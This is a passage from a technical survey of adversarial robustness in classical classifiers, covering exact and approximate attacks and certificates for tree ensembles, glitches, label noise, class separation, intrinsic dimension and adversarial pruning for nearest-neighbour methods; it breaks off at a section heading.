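Attacking each tree separately does not show whether a forest's prediction can be flipped, because fooling different trees may require incompatible changes. In an example from Calzavara and colleagues' 2023 paper, three trees vote on an input with x₁ = 11, and the attacker can change x₁ by up to 2. The first tree is wrong if x₁ falls to 10 or below, and the second is wrong if x₁ rises above 12. The third tree's threshold is 17, which the attacker cannot reach. The attacker can fool either of the first two trees but not both at once, so at least two of the three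 votes stay correct.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that the general problem is hard by showing that it contains 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "A or not B or C". The proof turns the list into an ensemble in three steps:

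1. Give each variable a feature, and let a value above 0.5 mean "yes".
2. For each condition, build a tree that tests its three features one after another. Exactly one path through the tree makes the condition false.
3. If there are 13 conditions, give the leaf at the end of that path the value −13 and every other leaf the value +1.

The outputs add up to 13 when all the conditions hold, and to at most −13 + 12 = −1 when any condition fails. The ensemble can therefore output a positive total only if some choice of values satisfies every condition.

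This proof shows that it can be hard to find an input with the other label at any distance, let alone the closest one. Finding one is easier for ensembles fitted to data, since the training set usually supplies inputs with both labels. How long an exact search for the closest one takes on such ensembles is a practical question.

### An exact search

Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The single tree from above shows how this works.

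The program has a predicate variable for each test. Let p₁ be 1 if x₁ ≤ 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let p₂ be 1 if x₂ ≤ 0.3 and 0 otherwise. It also has a leaf variable for each box: a for the lower left, b for the upper left and c for the right. A leaf variable is 1 if the changed input falls in that box. For the input (0.45, 0.10), the program is

minimise 0.05(1 − p₁) + 0.20(1 − p₂)

subject to

- a + b + c = 1, so exactly one leaf is active,
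- a + b = p₁, so the active leaf is on the correct side of the first split,
- a ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − b, so it is also on the correct side of the second split if the input goes left,
- −a + b + c ≥ 0, so the label is 1.

Setting p₁ to 0 activates the right-hand box and gives an objective value of 0.05. Keeping p₁ at 1 and setting p₂ to 0 activates the upper-left box and gives a value of 0.20. The solver returns the first solution. This objective measures the ℓ1 size of the change. For ℓ∞, the program instead minimises an extra variable that must be at least as large as the change in every feature.

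With many trees, each tree has its own leaf variables, but they all share the predicate variables so that the active leaves belong to the same input. If one tree splits x₁ at 0.4 and another at 0.5, a further constraint prevents the variable for x₁ ≤ 0.4 from exceeding the variable for x₁ ≤ 0.5. The last constraint, on the label, sums the values of the active leaves across all the trees.

The formulation can also exclude changes that produce impossible inputs. For example, if three yes-or-no features record the type of a payment card, a constraint can require exactly one of them to be 1. Without it, the solver might return an input with two card types, and the measured radius would be smaller than the change a real attacker would need.

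The program's size is proportional to the model's size, but the solving time can grow much faster. Solvers of this kind record the best attack found so far and a lower bound on the size of all attacks not yet ruled out, so an interrupted run still gives an upper and a lower bound on the radius.

When this is too slow, an attack alone may be enough. Kantchelian and colleagues give a greedy attack for ℓ0 that repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the total furthest towards the other label, until the label changes. To find that feature, it follows every path in each tree that the input could take after a change to at most one feature, so it visits each node no more than once per step. Leaf-based attacks work for other norms. They start from an input that already has the other label, list the leaves it falls in, and try replacing one leaf at a time to get a combination closer to the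 original input. Every step yields a valid adversarial example, but the search can get stuck where no single replacement helps.

### Certificates without a full search

The fastest way to certify an ensemble's prediction is to treat each tree separately. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, find the leaf least favourable to the original label that an allowed change can reach in each tree, and add up the values of these leaves. If the total still favours the original label, no allowed change can flip the prediction. This takes time proportional to the number of leaves.

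An example with two stumps (trees with a single split) shows why the certificate can be loose. The first stump outputs −1 when x₁ is at least 0.5 and +1 otherwise. The second outputs −1 when x₁ is below 0.4 and +1 otherwise. The model adds both outputs to a constant of 0.5 and predicts label 1 if the total is positive.

| x₁ | First stump | Second stump | Total with constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
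| from 0.4 to just under 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 or more | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |

At x₁ = 0.45, a change of up to 0.1 can reach all three rows. Each stump can give −1 somewhere in that range, so the certificate's total is −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, and it cannot rule out an attack. But the true worst case is +0.5, and no change to x₁ flips this prediction. The certificate fails because it adds one stump's output for x₁ below 0.4 to the other's output for x₁ of at least 0.5, and x₁ cannot be both. More trees can add more of these impossible combinations. Andriushchenko and Hein found the bound quite tight in practice, but they had trained their ensembles to do well on it, so their result is weak evidence that the bound is tight for ordinary ensembles.

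For stumps, the worst case under ℓ∞ can be computed exactly. Each stump uses one feature, and the attacker can change every feature independently by up to ε, so the worst case for the whole ensemble is the sum of the worst cases for each feature. The algorithm finds each of these by sorting the thresholds on that feature, moving through them in order while updating the total of its stumps, and keeping the lowest total the attacker can reach with a change of at most ε. The table above shows this calculation for one feature. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time for T stumps is of order T log T.

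As ε grows, the worst-case total never rises, and it can fall only when ε reaches the distance to another threshold. Using the same procedure in a binary search over these distances therefore gives the exact radius, the smallest ε at which the label can change.

The method depends on both the norm and the depth of the trees. Under ℓ1, all the features share one perturbation budget, so the attacker must choose which thresholds to cross. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, and Calzavara and colleagues note that the hardness result for trees largely extends to stumps. In deeper trees, a leaf can depend on several features at once, so even under ℓ∞ the worst case can no longer be found by treating each feature separately.

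Clique-based bounds offer a compromise for deeper trees. They rely on the fact that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, some point lies in all of them. The method builds a graph with a node for each reachable leaf and a link between any two overlapping leaves from different trees. A possible combination of leaves is then a clique, a set of nodes that are all linked to each other, with one node from each tree. Listing all the cliques would give the exact worst case but usually takes too long, so the method divides the trees into small groups, finds the worst clique in each group, and adds up the results. Groups of one tree give the same certificate as bounding each tree separately, and a single group of all the trees gives the exact answer. For the two stumps above, a group of two is enough to exclude the impossible combination.

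Veritas, a verification tool, searches the same combinations by choosing a leaf in one tree at a time. For each partial combination, it computes an optimistic estimate of how far the total could still move, then extends the most promising combination first. Its upper and lower bounds on the worst-case output get closer as it runs, so a user can stop it once the bounds show whether the prediction can flip.

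### Ensembles designed for verification

All of these methods take the ensemble as given, whereas Calzavara and colleagues train ensembles to be easy to verify. Their ensembles must have "large spread", meaning that any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change to defend against. A change of at most k to a feature can then cross that feature's thresholds in only one tree. In the earlier example, the thresholds at 12 and 17 meet this condition for k = 2, but those at 10 and 12 do not.

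Under this condition, attacks on different trees change different features, so they cannot interfere with each other. To fool a majority of m trees, an attacker can combine the (m + 1)/2 smallest attacks on single trees. The size of the combined attack is the largest of the individual sizes under ℓ∞, their sum under ℓ1, and the square root of the sum of their squares under ℓ2. Verification therefore takes little more than a pass through each tree and a sort.

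Ordinary forests do not meet the condition, because their trees tend to reuse the same thresholds on important features. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues tried, any two trees violated it. Their fitting method starts from a large random forest, picks trees with few conflicts and pushes the remaining conflicting thresholds apart. The next table gives the results for 101 trees of depth at most six, at the largest ℓ∞ change tested on each data set. It gives a range where SILVA, the verifier for ordinary forests, could not settle every test input within a second.

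| Data set | Change | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary robust accuracy | Large-spread accuracy | Large-spread robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 v 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 62–72% | 99% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 0.015 | 96% | 50–52% | 92% | 89% |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.015 | 98% | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 81% | 85% | 82% |

The method works very well on the digits and rather badly on spam, where it loses nine points of accuracy and gains only one point of robust accuracy. On the malware data, robust accuracy rises by ten points and accuracy falls by the same amount. The changes it defends against are also small, since 0.015 of the pixel range is about four of 255 grey levels. Defending against larger changes requires refitting the ensemble with the thresholds further apart, which usually lowers accuracy further.

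Verifying a large-spread ensemble takes much less time than verifying an ordinary forest. On the digits, the verifier for large-spread ensembles settled every test image in 129 seconds in total, while SILVA left 166 of about 4,200 images undecided for the ordinary forest, even with ten minutes per image.

### Tree ensembles against other models

The exact search let Kantchelian and colleagues compare tree ensembles with other classifiers by their smallest adversarial changes. They trained seven types of model on 11,876 MNIST training images to tell the digit 2 from the digit 6. For each model, they measured how far they had to change each of 100 test images to flip its classification, using images that all the models classified correctly. An eighth model was a version of the boosted trees hardened by adding adversarial examples during fitting.

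| Model | Test error | Measured size of the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression with an ℓ2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000, depth 4) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | exact |
| Maximum of 30 linear classifiers per class | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | upper bound |
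| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | upper bound |
| Hardened boosted trees (1,000, depth 6) | 0.20% | upper bound |

The boosted trees and the random forest were among the most accurate of the seven classifiers, but they were the easiest to fool under all four norms. Negligible changes were enough to fool them under ℓ1 and ℓ2. The support vector machine, which compares an input with selected training points, seemed the hardest to fool.

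The neural network and the support vector machine may be less robust than they look, because Kantchelian and colleagues had only gradient attacks and, for ℓ0, a greedy search to test them with. The trees' disadvantage is better established against the linear models and the maximum of linear classifiers, where both sides of the comparison are exact. Logistic regression is entirely linear but was harder to fool than the trees, which counts against the idea, suggested by Goodfellow and colleagues for neural networks, that linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples.

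The trees are probably weak partly because of where their thresholds sit. Most pixels in an MNIST image are blank. A tree that tests whether a pixel is blank may put its threshold halfway between zero and the faintest grey in the training images, so a change too small to see can cross it. With 1,000 trees, an attacker has many such thresholds to choose from. If this is right, the size of the effect depends on the data, and we can infer little about tables of payments or medical records from a single pair of digits.

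The hardened model, which was fitted using adversarial examples with up to 28 changed pixels, seemed the most robust of all under ℓ0. Under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, it was easier to fool than the original boosted trees. The losses are more certain than the gain because the exact search did not finish on the hardened model even after a day. The changes it found do fool the model, but it may have missed smaller ones.

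### Small trees

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that small models can be very fragile when the attacker may change yes-or-no features, even though smaller trees have fewer thresholds. Their theorem concerns rule lists, which are trees that branch to one side only, such as "if A, predict 0; otherwise, if B, predict 1; otherwise, predict 0".

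Suppose this list fits 1,000 training points, of which 400 have label 1, and 50 of those 400 have feature A. An attacker can give feature A to each of the other 350, which makes the list predict 0 for all of them. The attacker can also give feature B to the points with label 0 that reach the last rule, so that the list predicts 1. One change per point is enough. In general, if each rule tests one feature and predicts the commonest label among the points it applies to, and the first rule predicts 0, one change per point raises the error by at least

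(n₊ − n̄₊) / n,

where n is the number of points, n₊ is the number with label 1, and n̄₊ is the number of those that the list handles before its first rule that predicts 1. Here the increase is at least (400 − 50)/1,000, or 35 percentage points. If a rule can combine up to l features, and rule number I is the first to predict 1, the attacker may need up to l + I − 1 changes per point.

This result assumes that an attacker can change every feature equally easily, including the one in the first rule. If that rule tests something hard to fake, such as the age of an account, the attacker may not be able to cause the guaranteed damage in practice.

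Hsu and colleagues also attacked small trees on six data sets about income, credit, reoffending, health and bank marketing. For each data set they listed the trees that fitted almost as well as the best one, which numbered between about 100,000 and 1.5 million on average. They then used the exact search to attack the best tree with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, and gave the same altered inputs to the other trees. Trees that disagreed more often with the best tree on ordinary inputs tended to be more accurate on the altered ones. The rank correlation was positive on all six data sets and above 0.7 on four.

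Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping such trees in reserve and switching to one after an attack. This could stop an attacker who reuses old adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that the reserve trees are robust, because the attack targeted only the best tree. An attacker who learns which tree is now in use can run the same search on it.

### Glitches

Any classifier with a cut-off treats some nearly identical inputs differently, often rightly. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies a narrower fault that a cut-off cannot explain. A glitch occurs when a small, steady increase in one feature makes the output jump one way and then back. The two stumps above have a glitch, since their total rises from 0.5 to 2.5 as x₁ passes 0.4 and returns to 0.5 as x₁ passes 0.5. The magnitude of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance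 between the outer inputs, here about 2/0.1 = 20.

A more worrying example comes from a boosted model that Chandra and colleagues trained to predict whether a breast tumour is malignant. One of its features measures how many dents there are in the outlines of the cells, and more dents usually point to cancer. With all the other features fixed, the model gave these outputs:

| Mean concave points | Predicted probability of malignancy |
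|---|---|
| 0.0507 | 0.80 |
| 0.0526 | 0.29 |
| 0.0539 | 0.71 |

Three oncologists agreed that this was an anomaly. However, the input is artificial, because another of its features, the standard error of the cell radius, is −0.6, and a standard error cannot be negative. The model may well give the same outputs for a small positive value, since a tree's output can change only when a feature crosses a threshold. But the example shows that a search over all inputs can return ones that no patient would have.

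Finding glitches is NP-complete for ensembles, even if no tree is deeper than four levels. Chandra and colleagues adapted the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues by giving it three copies of the variables, one for each input. They applied it to 15 models of 4 to 1,000 trees and found glitches in all of them. In a model that predicts bankruptcy, all 16 features had at least one glitch.

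Glitches were much rarer than ordinary adversarial examples near real test inputs. On the ijcnn1 data set, the search covered changes of up to 0.004 around 2,200 test inputs. For a boosted model trained for robustness, 258 of these inputs had an adversarial example in that range and 34 had a glitch. Robust training did not reliably remove glitches. It reduced the number of inputs with a glitch from 72 to zero on Webspam, but the robust model had more such inputs than the ordinary one on ijcnn1 (34 against 31) and Diabetes (23 against 15).

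## Judging whether the data allow a robust local classifier

A small robustness radius can come from the classifier or from the data. If the boundary runs along one edge of a wide gap between classes, a better fit can move it towards the middle. But if nearly identical payments have different labels, no classifier can get them all right and also resist small changes. Before attributing a small radius to the fitting method, it is worth checking how noisy the labels are, how far apart the classes lie, how densely training points surround new inputs, and how many dimensions the data really occupy.

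### Label noise

For any fixed k, the robustness radius of k-NN at an input x tends to zero as the training set grows, if η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues proved this for inputs that have a density, with η continuous near x. They take a tiny ball around x, which contains many separate groups of k training points once there is enough data. Each group has some chance of having only label 1 and some chance of having only label 0, so with enough groups both kinds almost certainly occur. An attacker can then reach a group with the label opposite to the prediction at x without leaving the ball.

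Suppose every point has a 10% chance of getting its less likely label. In a group of three, the less likely label has a majority with probability 0.028, so the chance that this happens in at least one of 100 separate groups is 94%. More training data makes nearest-neighbour classifiers less robust to this noise. If the points are spread evenly over a unit square, the nearest one with an atypical label is on average 0.05 away with 1,000 training points and 0.005 away with 100,000, and a move of that size is enough to flip 1-NN. This loss of robustness can't be detected from accuracy alone. With this much noise, the error of 3-NN tends to 12.2% as the training set grows, while its robust accuracy at any fixed perturbation size tends to zero.

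A much larger k avoids this. If k is of order √(dn log n), where d is the number of features and n the number of training points, the robustness of k-NN approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier. With so many votes, the share of label 1 is close to its expected value in every ball of k training points, so an attacker cannot find a ball where it is far off. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is about 960 neighbours, ignoring constants, or almost a tenth of the training set. Wang and colleagues considered this too many for practical use and left open what happens between the two cases.

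Later work has mostly closed that gap. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, proved that k only has to grow faster than log n, with k/n still tending to zero. For accuracy alone, Stone's theorem lets k grow arbitrarily slowly. The logarithm appears because the number of different neighbourhoods grows only as a power of n, while the chance of a misleading vote in any one of them falls exponentially with k. They also showed that growth proportional to log n is not always enough. In their counterexample, inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and η(x) = x, so the two labels are almost equally likely near the midpoint and misleading votes keep occurring there.

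The result does not determine a particular k. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, and both 20 and 200 neighbours could belong to a sequence that satisfies the condition. Its standard of robustness also differs from that of Wang and colleagues, because the size of the perturbation varies from input to input.

A rough test for overlapping classes is to measure the distance from each of some held-out points to the nearest training point with a different label, using larger and larger parts of the training set. The distance keeps shrinking if the classes overlap and levels off if there is a gap between them. With many features, all distances shrink slowly, so the difference may be hard to see. Having a second person relabel a sample is then more informative.

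### Distance between classes

Data are r-separated if points of different classes are always more than 2r apart. If we knew exactly where each class lies, we could then get perfect robust accuracy at perturbation size r by giving every input the label of the nearest class. A classifier fitted to a sample may put the boundary elsewhere.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri studied in 2020 which methods approach the best possible robust accuracy as the number of training examples, n, grows. They call a method r-consistent if its robust accuracy at any perturbation size slightly below r approaches the highest any classifier can achieve at r. On r-separated data, k-NN is r-consistent whenever k/n tends to zero, even with k = 1.

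If an attacker moves a typical input x with label 1 by less than r, to x′, every training point with label 0 is still more than r from x′, because it was more than 2r from x. If the training set is large enough, at least k training points are close enough to x to be within r of x′. These all have label 1, so the k nearest neighbours of x′ do too. One neighbour is enough because there is no noise to average out.

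The argument fails for a histogram classifier, which divides the input space into cells without using the labels, because the cell that contains x′ may hold none of the points near x. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, the empty cell between the classes gets label 0 by default, which puts the boundary at 0.25, the edge of the class with label 1. A change of 0.1 can then flip the prediction for every input with label 1 above 0.15. These inputs make up two fifths of that class, or a fifth of all inputs if the classes are equally common, so robust accuracy at 0.1 is only 0.8. More data does not help the histogram classifier, because the cell stays empty. With more data, the 1-NN boundary approaches 0.375, the middle of the gap, and its robust accuracy at 0.1 approaches 1.

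Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri found a larger difference on the Half Moons data, two interlocking crescents of points. As the training set grew, the robust accuracy of 1-NN at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.1 approached 1, while that of the histogram classifier approached 0.5. This is probably because the cells shrink as data accumulate, so empty cells with the default label reach the edge of the other crescent.

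None of this proves that ordinary decision trees fail on separated data, and the theorem does not cover them either. In the one-dimensional example, CART would put its threshold near 0.375, midway between the closest points of the two classes, and do as well as 1-NN.

With two features, though, a tree can have a similar problem. Suppose label 0 lies on the line x₂ = x₁ and label 1 on the line x₂ = x₁ + 1. A diagonal boundary halfway between them resists ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.25. A tree has to approximate this diagonal with a staircase. If the steps are 0.2 wide and high, the best staircase resists changes of up to 0.20, but if they are 0.9, it resists changes of only up to 0.025. Both staircases classify the data perfectly, and the usual procedure stops splitting once every leaf is pure, so it does not favour the finer one. It is therefore plausible that trees are often less robust than the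 gap between classes allows, but how often has to be measured.

### The best classifier when classes overlap

If the classes are not separated, perfect robust accuracy is out of reach, and the Bayes optimal classifier can be a poor standard. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's example of an η that keeps crossing one half spreads the inputs evenly between 0 and 1, with

η(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) sin(4πx/r).

(The printed formula omits the factor of one half before the sine, which is needed to keep the probabilities from exceeding 1.) With r = 0.1, η completes a full cycle every 0.05, so the more probable label changes within 0.1 of every input. The Bayes optimal classifier is right 82% of the time, but its robust accuracy at 0.1 is zero. A rule that always predicts label 1 is right only half the time, but no perturbation can change its prediction, so its robust accuracy is also one half.

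The r-optimal classifier is the one with the highest robust accuracy at size r. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues introduced it in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. To construct it, choose two sets of inputs, S₀ and S₁, that maximise

P(x is in S₀ and has label 0) + P(x is in S₁ and has label 1),

subject to S₀ and S₁ being more than 2r apart. The classifier then predicts 0 everywhere within r of S₀ and 1 everywhere within r of S₁. It gives up on the inputs that belong to neither set.

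For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η is 0.1 below the midpoint and 0.9 above it. For small r, the best classifier is not robust within r of the midpoint, so its robust accuracy is 0.9(1 − 2r), or 0.81 at r = 0.05. Once r exceeds about 0.22, this falls below one half, and always predicting the same label is better. If an attacker can make changes that large, no method can produce a useful robust classifier for these data.

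Using a single value of r can sacrifice robustness when the gaps between classes differ in size. Suppose label 1 lies between 0 and 1 and between 6.2 and 7, and label 0 lies between 5 and 6. The gap between 6 and 6.2 limits r to 0.1. Boundaries at 1.1 and 3 both satisfy this r, but with the boundary at 3, any input between 0 and 1 can change by up to 2 without crossing it.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) therefore let the size of the region vary between inputs. Their ideal classifier agrees with the Bayes optimal classifier wherever data occur, and elsewhere uses the label of the nearest point where data occur. In the example, this puts the boundaries at 3 and 6.1. No equally accurate classifier can be robust over a larger region around every input. k-NN approaches this ideal when k grows faster than log n. Histogram classifiers may not, again because of empty cells.

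The 2021 ideal never trades accuracy for robustness, so its radius can be close to zero near a boundary between overlapping classes, and in the sine example it is hardly robust anywhere. The r-optimal classifier better suits someone who must resist changes of a known size and will accept the loss of accuracy.

### How far apart image classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) examined whether image classes overlap by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Robustness to perturbations of size ε requires a gap of at least 2ε between classes, because the boundary must be at least ε from both.

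| Data set | Usual perturbation ε | Gap needed | Smallest gap within training set | Smallest gap from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the gaps are wide enough, though SVHN's only narrowly. SVHN's figure of 0.094 excludes three of its 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy image. The ImageNet subset also has a few such exceptions.

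Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on these data. This seems right for the images they measured, but it is less certain for all the images that could occur, since a larger sample might contain closer pairs from different classes. Their existence proof also uses a classifier that measures the distance to every possible image of each class, which they point out is not the same as 1-NN on a finite training set.

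That difference matters a great deal in practice. A wide gap keeps images of other classes away from an input, but 1-NN also needs a training image of the right class nearby. A photograph of a black cat on a white sofa may be 0.3 from the nearest dog and 0.6 from the nearest cat. The classes can be perfectly separated and 1-NN will still get this photograph wrong, even without an attack. MNIST has more than three times the gap it needs, yet ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 cost 1-NN about 24 percentage points of accuracy in the tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues. (Their classifier chose neighbours by ℓ2 distance, so the two measurements do not match exactly.)

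### Density around test points

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated how close the training points have to be. Let g be the gap between two classes and ε the perturbation size, and suppose that every possible input has a training point of its own class within a distance δ. After an attack, the input is at most δ + ε from that training point and at least g − ε from any point of the other class. The prediction therefore stays correct if

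δ + ε < g − ε, or δ < g − 2ε.

For CIFAR-10, with g = 0.212 and ε = 0.031, the condition requires every possible image to have a training image of its class that differs from it by less than 0.150 in every pixel. Two photographs of different cats are rarely that similar. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so failing it does not prove that 1-NN is fragile.

The requirement is weaker if the classes lie on flat, parallel sheets. An attack that pushes an input straight off its sheet moves it at right angles to the line towards its nearest training point, so the distance to that point grows only from δ to √(δ² + ε²). If the sheets are 2 apart, 1-NN is safe as long as δ is less than 2√(1 − ε). At ε = 0.5, δ must be below 1.41, compared with 1 under the general condition.

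Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compared 1-NN with a method that is guaranteed to label points correctly only inside a ball around each training point. They use this method as a simplified model of adversarial training, which fits a neural network to attacked copies of the training points. On k-dimensional parallel sheets, the ball method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as 1-NN to be equally robust, which is at least 32 times as many when k = 10.

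1-NN may still need an enormous number of training points. For two square sheets of side 20, a regular grid needs 450 points in total to bring δ down to 1, however many features the data have. For ten-dimensional sheets of the same side length, it needs about 10¹⁵ points per sheet.

The half-gap certificate gives a direct check on real data. It uses two distances for each held-out point, a to the nearest training point of its own class and b to the nearest training point of any other class. The share of points for which (b − a)/2 is at least ε is a lower bound on the robust accuracy of 1-NN, and the two distances help to explain a low share. If a = 0.9 and b = 1.0, the certified change is only 0.05, but the other class is far away. More data that reduced a to 0.3 would raise the certified change to 0.35 if b stayed the same. If b is below 2ε, more data of the same kind will not raise the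 point's certified change to ε. The remaining options are to correct a wrong label, find better features or accept that the point is not robust.

### Intrinsic dimension

The sheets show that the number of features can matter less than the number of dimensions the data occupy. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this about nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use the local intrinsic dimension (LID), which describes how quickly the number of points near an input grows with distance. If the LID is ℓ, doubling a small distance multiplies the expected number of points within it by 2^ℓ. A common estimate from the distances d₁ to d_k of the k nearest neighbours is

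LID ≈ −1 / average of ln(dᵢ/d_k).

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.7, while distances of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 give about 10.5. Four neighbours are far too few for a reliable estimate, and 100 is more common. In high dimensions, the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, so a small move can change which one is nearest.

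Their theorem concerns an attacker who moves an input straight towards its k-th nearest neighbour. In a large enough data set, that neighbour becomes the nearest, in terms of expected numbers of points, once the attacker has covered slightly more than

1 − (2k)^(−2/LID)

of the distance. For the 100th neighbour this is 41% at an LID of 20, 19% at 50 and 10% at 100. The theorem assumes ℓ2 distance and an LID that varies continuously around the input, and it covers only moves of less than half the distance.

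Amsaleg and colleagues tested the formula on a billion SIFT descriptors, which are numerical summaries of image patches. Only 22 of 10,000 inputs had to be moved farther than the formula predicts. On features that neural networks had extracted from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, the necessary move also shrank as the LID rose, but more slowly than the formula predicts. Amsaleg and colleagues attribute the slower decline to the smaller data sets, since the theorem requires more data as the LID rises.

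Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, corrected a later version of the result, which appeared in the journal paper *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack*. The journal paper gives a threshold of 1 − (1/k)^(1/LID) for making the k-th neighbour the nearest, and treats any larger move as certain to succeed. Furon derived the full distribution of the necessary move and showed that a move of a given size succeeds only with some probability. By Furon's formula, a move of exactly the threshold size makes the 100th neighbour the nearest in about 37% of cases. The necessary move still shrinks as LID grows, and for a large LID it is typically about ln(k)/LID of the distance.

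These results do not involve labels, which limits what they imply about classifiers. Making the 100th neighbour the nearest flips a 1-NN prediction only if that neighbour belongs to another class. Where labels are noisy, some close neighbours belong to other classes, and the results help to explain why an attacker can reach them so easily. Where classes are separated and data are dense, the nearest 100 or 1,000 neighbours may all have the same label, so reordering them does not change the prediction. Amsaleg and colleagues describe the vulnerability as inevitable when both the data set and its intrinsic dimension grow, whatever the data. Their theorem supports this for the order of the neighbours but not for the predicted label.

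Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that the classes are separated and the labels have no noise. They emphasise the codimension, which is the number of features minus the dimension of the sheet on which the data lie. A high codimension gives a neural network many directions in which its boundary can come close to the sheet. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) also finds that a higher codimension makes models easier to fool. The long Voronoi cells of 1-NN protect it in all the directions away from the sheet if training points cover the sheet densely.

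Their experiments fit the theory, though most of the attacks targeted models other than 1-NN. On two concentric circles with up to 500 extra dimensions, ordinary networks became easier to fool as dimensions were added, while 1-NN labelled almost all of the networks' adversarial examples correctly. On the two square sheets, 1-NN made no errors when trained on the 450 points, while an adversarially trained network was still easy to fool after training on 6,498. The condition for flat sheets guarantees 1-NN's predictions for every change below 0.75, so its result does not depend only on the choice of attack.

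The evidence from MNIST is mixed. On adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.5, 1-NN was 78% accurate and an adversarially trained network was 0% accurate, but the examples had been designed to fool the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled 1-NN and did not change the network's predictions. Some of the resulting images had started to look like the digit that 1-NN predicted, so it is debatable whether those predictions were mistakes.

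The two arguments are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether the close neighbours include points of another class. Some general theorems about high-dimensional data imply that adversarial examples are inevitable, but they assume that the probability of each class is not concentrated in small regions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that these theorems do not apply when it is concentrated, and that a robust classifier exists if the regions are also well separated.

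For natural images, the main obstacle to a robust 1-NN on pixels is probably that the training data are too sparse. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) puts the intrinsic dimension of natural images at about 10 or 24, depending on the estimator. Both figures are far below the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, but halving the distance to the nearest training image still takes about 1,000 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 17 million times as much in 24.

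## Removing conflicting training points before fitting

When training points of different classes lie close together, an ordinary local classifier puts a boundary between them, and a small perturbation can change its prediction for inputs near that boundary. Adversarial pruning, which Yang and colleagues introduced, deletes some of these points before fitting. It doesn't change the fitting method, so k-NN, a tree or a forest can all use the same pruned data.

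### The procedure

1. Choose r, the perturbation size to defend against.
2. Link every two training points that have different labels and are at most 2r apart.
3. Delete the smallest set of points that leaves no links.
4. Fit any local classifier to the remaining points.

The distance in step 2 is 2r to leave room for a boundary at least r from both points.

Suppose class A has training points at 0 and 0.2 on a line, class B has points at 0.3 and 0.9, and r is 0.2. The point at 0.3 is within 2r = 0.4 of both A points, and no other pair of points from opposite classes is that close, so deleting it removes every conflict.

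| 1-NN | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Robustness radius at 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Robustness radius at 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Robustness radius at 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The point at 0.9 now has a smaller margin, but it is still above the required 0.2. More importantly, new inputs near 0.3 now get label A, which is an improvement if the deleted point was mislabelled but a mistake if class B does occur there.

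Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. An attacker can move the input at 0.2 anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and the input at 0.3 anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. A classifier can't give both labels to the overlap, so it must get at least one of the two inputs wrong under attack. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) shows that, with two classes, the smallest number of deletions is also the smallest number of training points that any model can get wrong under attack. Step 3 is therefore a useful measurement even for someone who doesn't intend to prune.

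### Finding the smallest set

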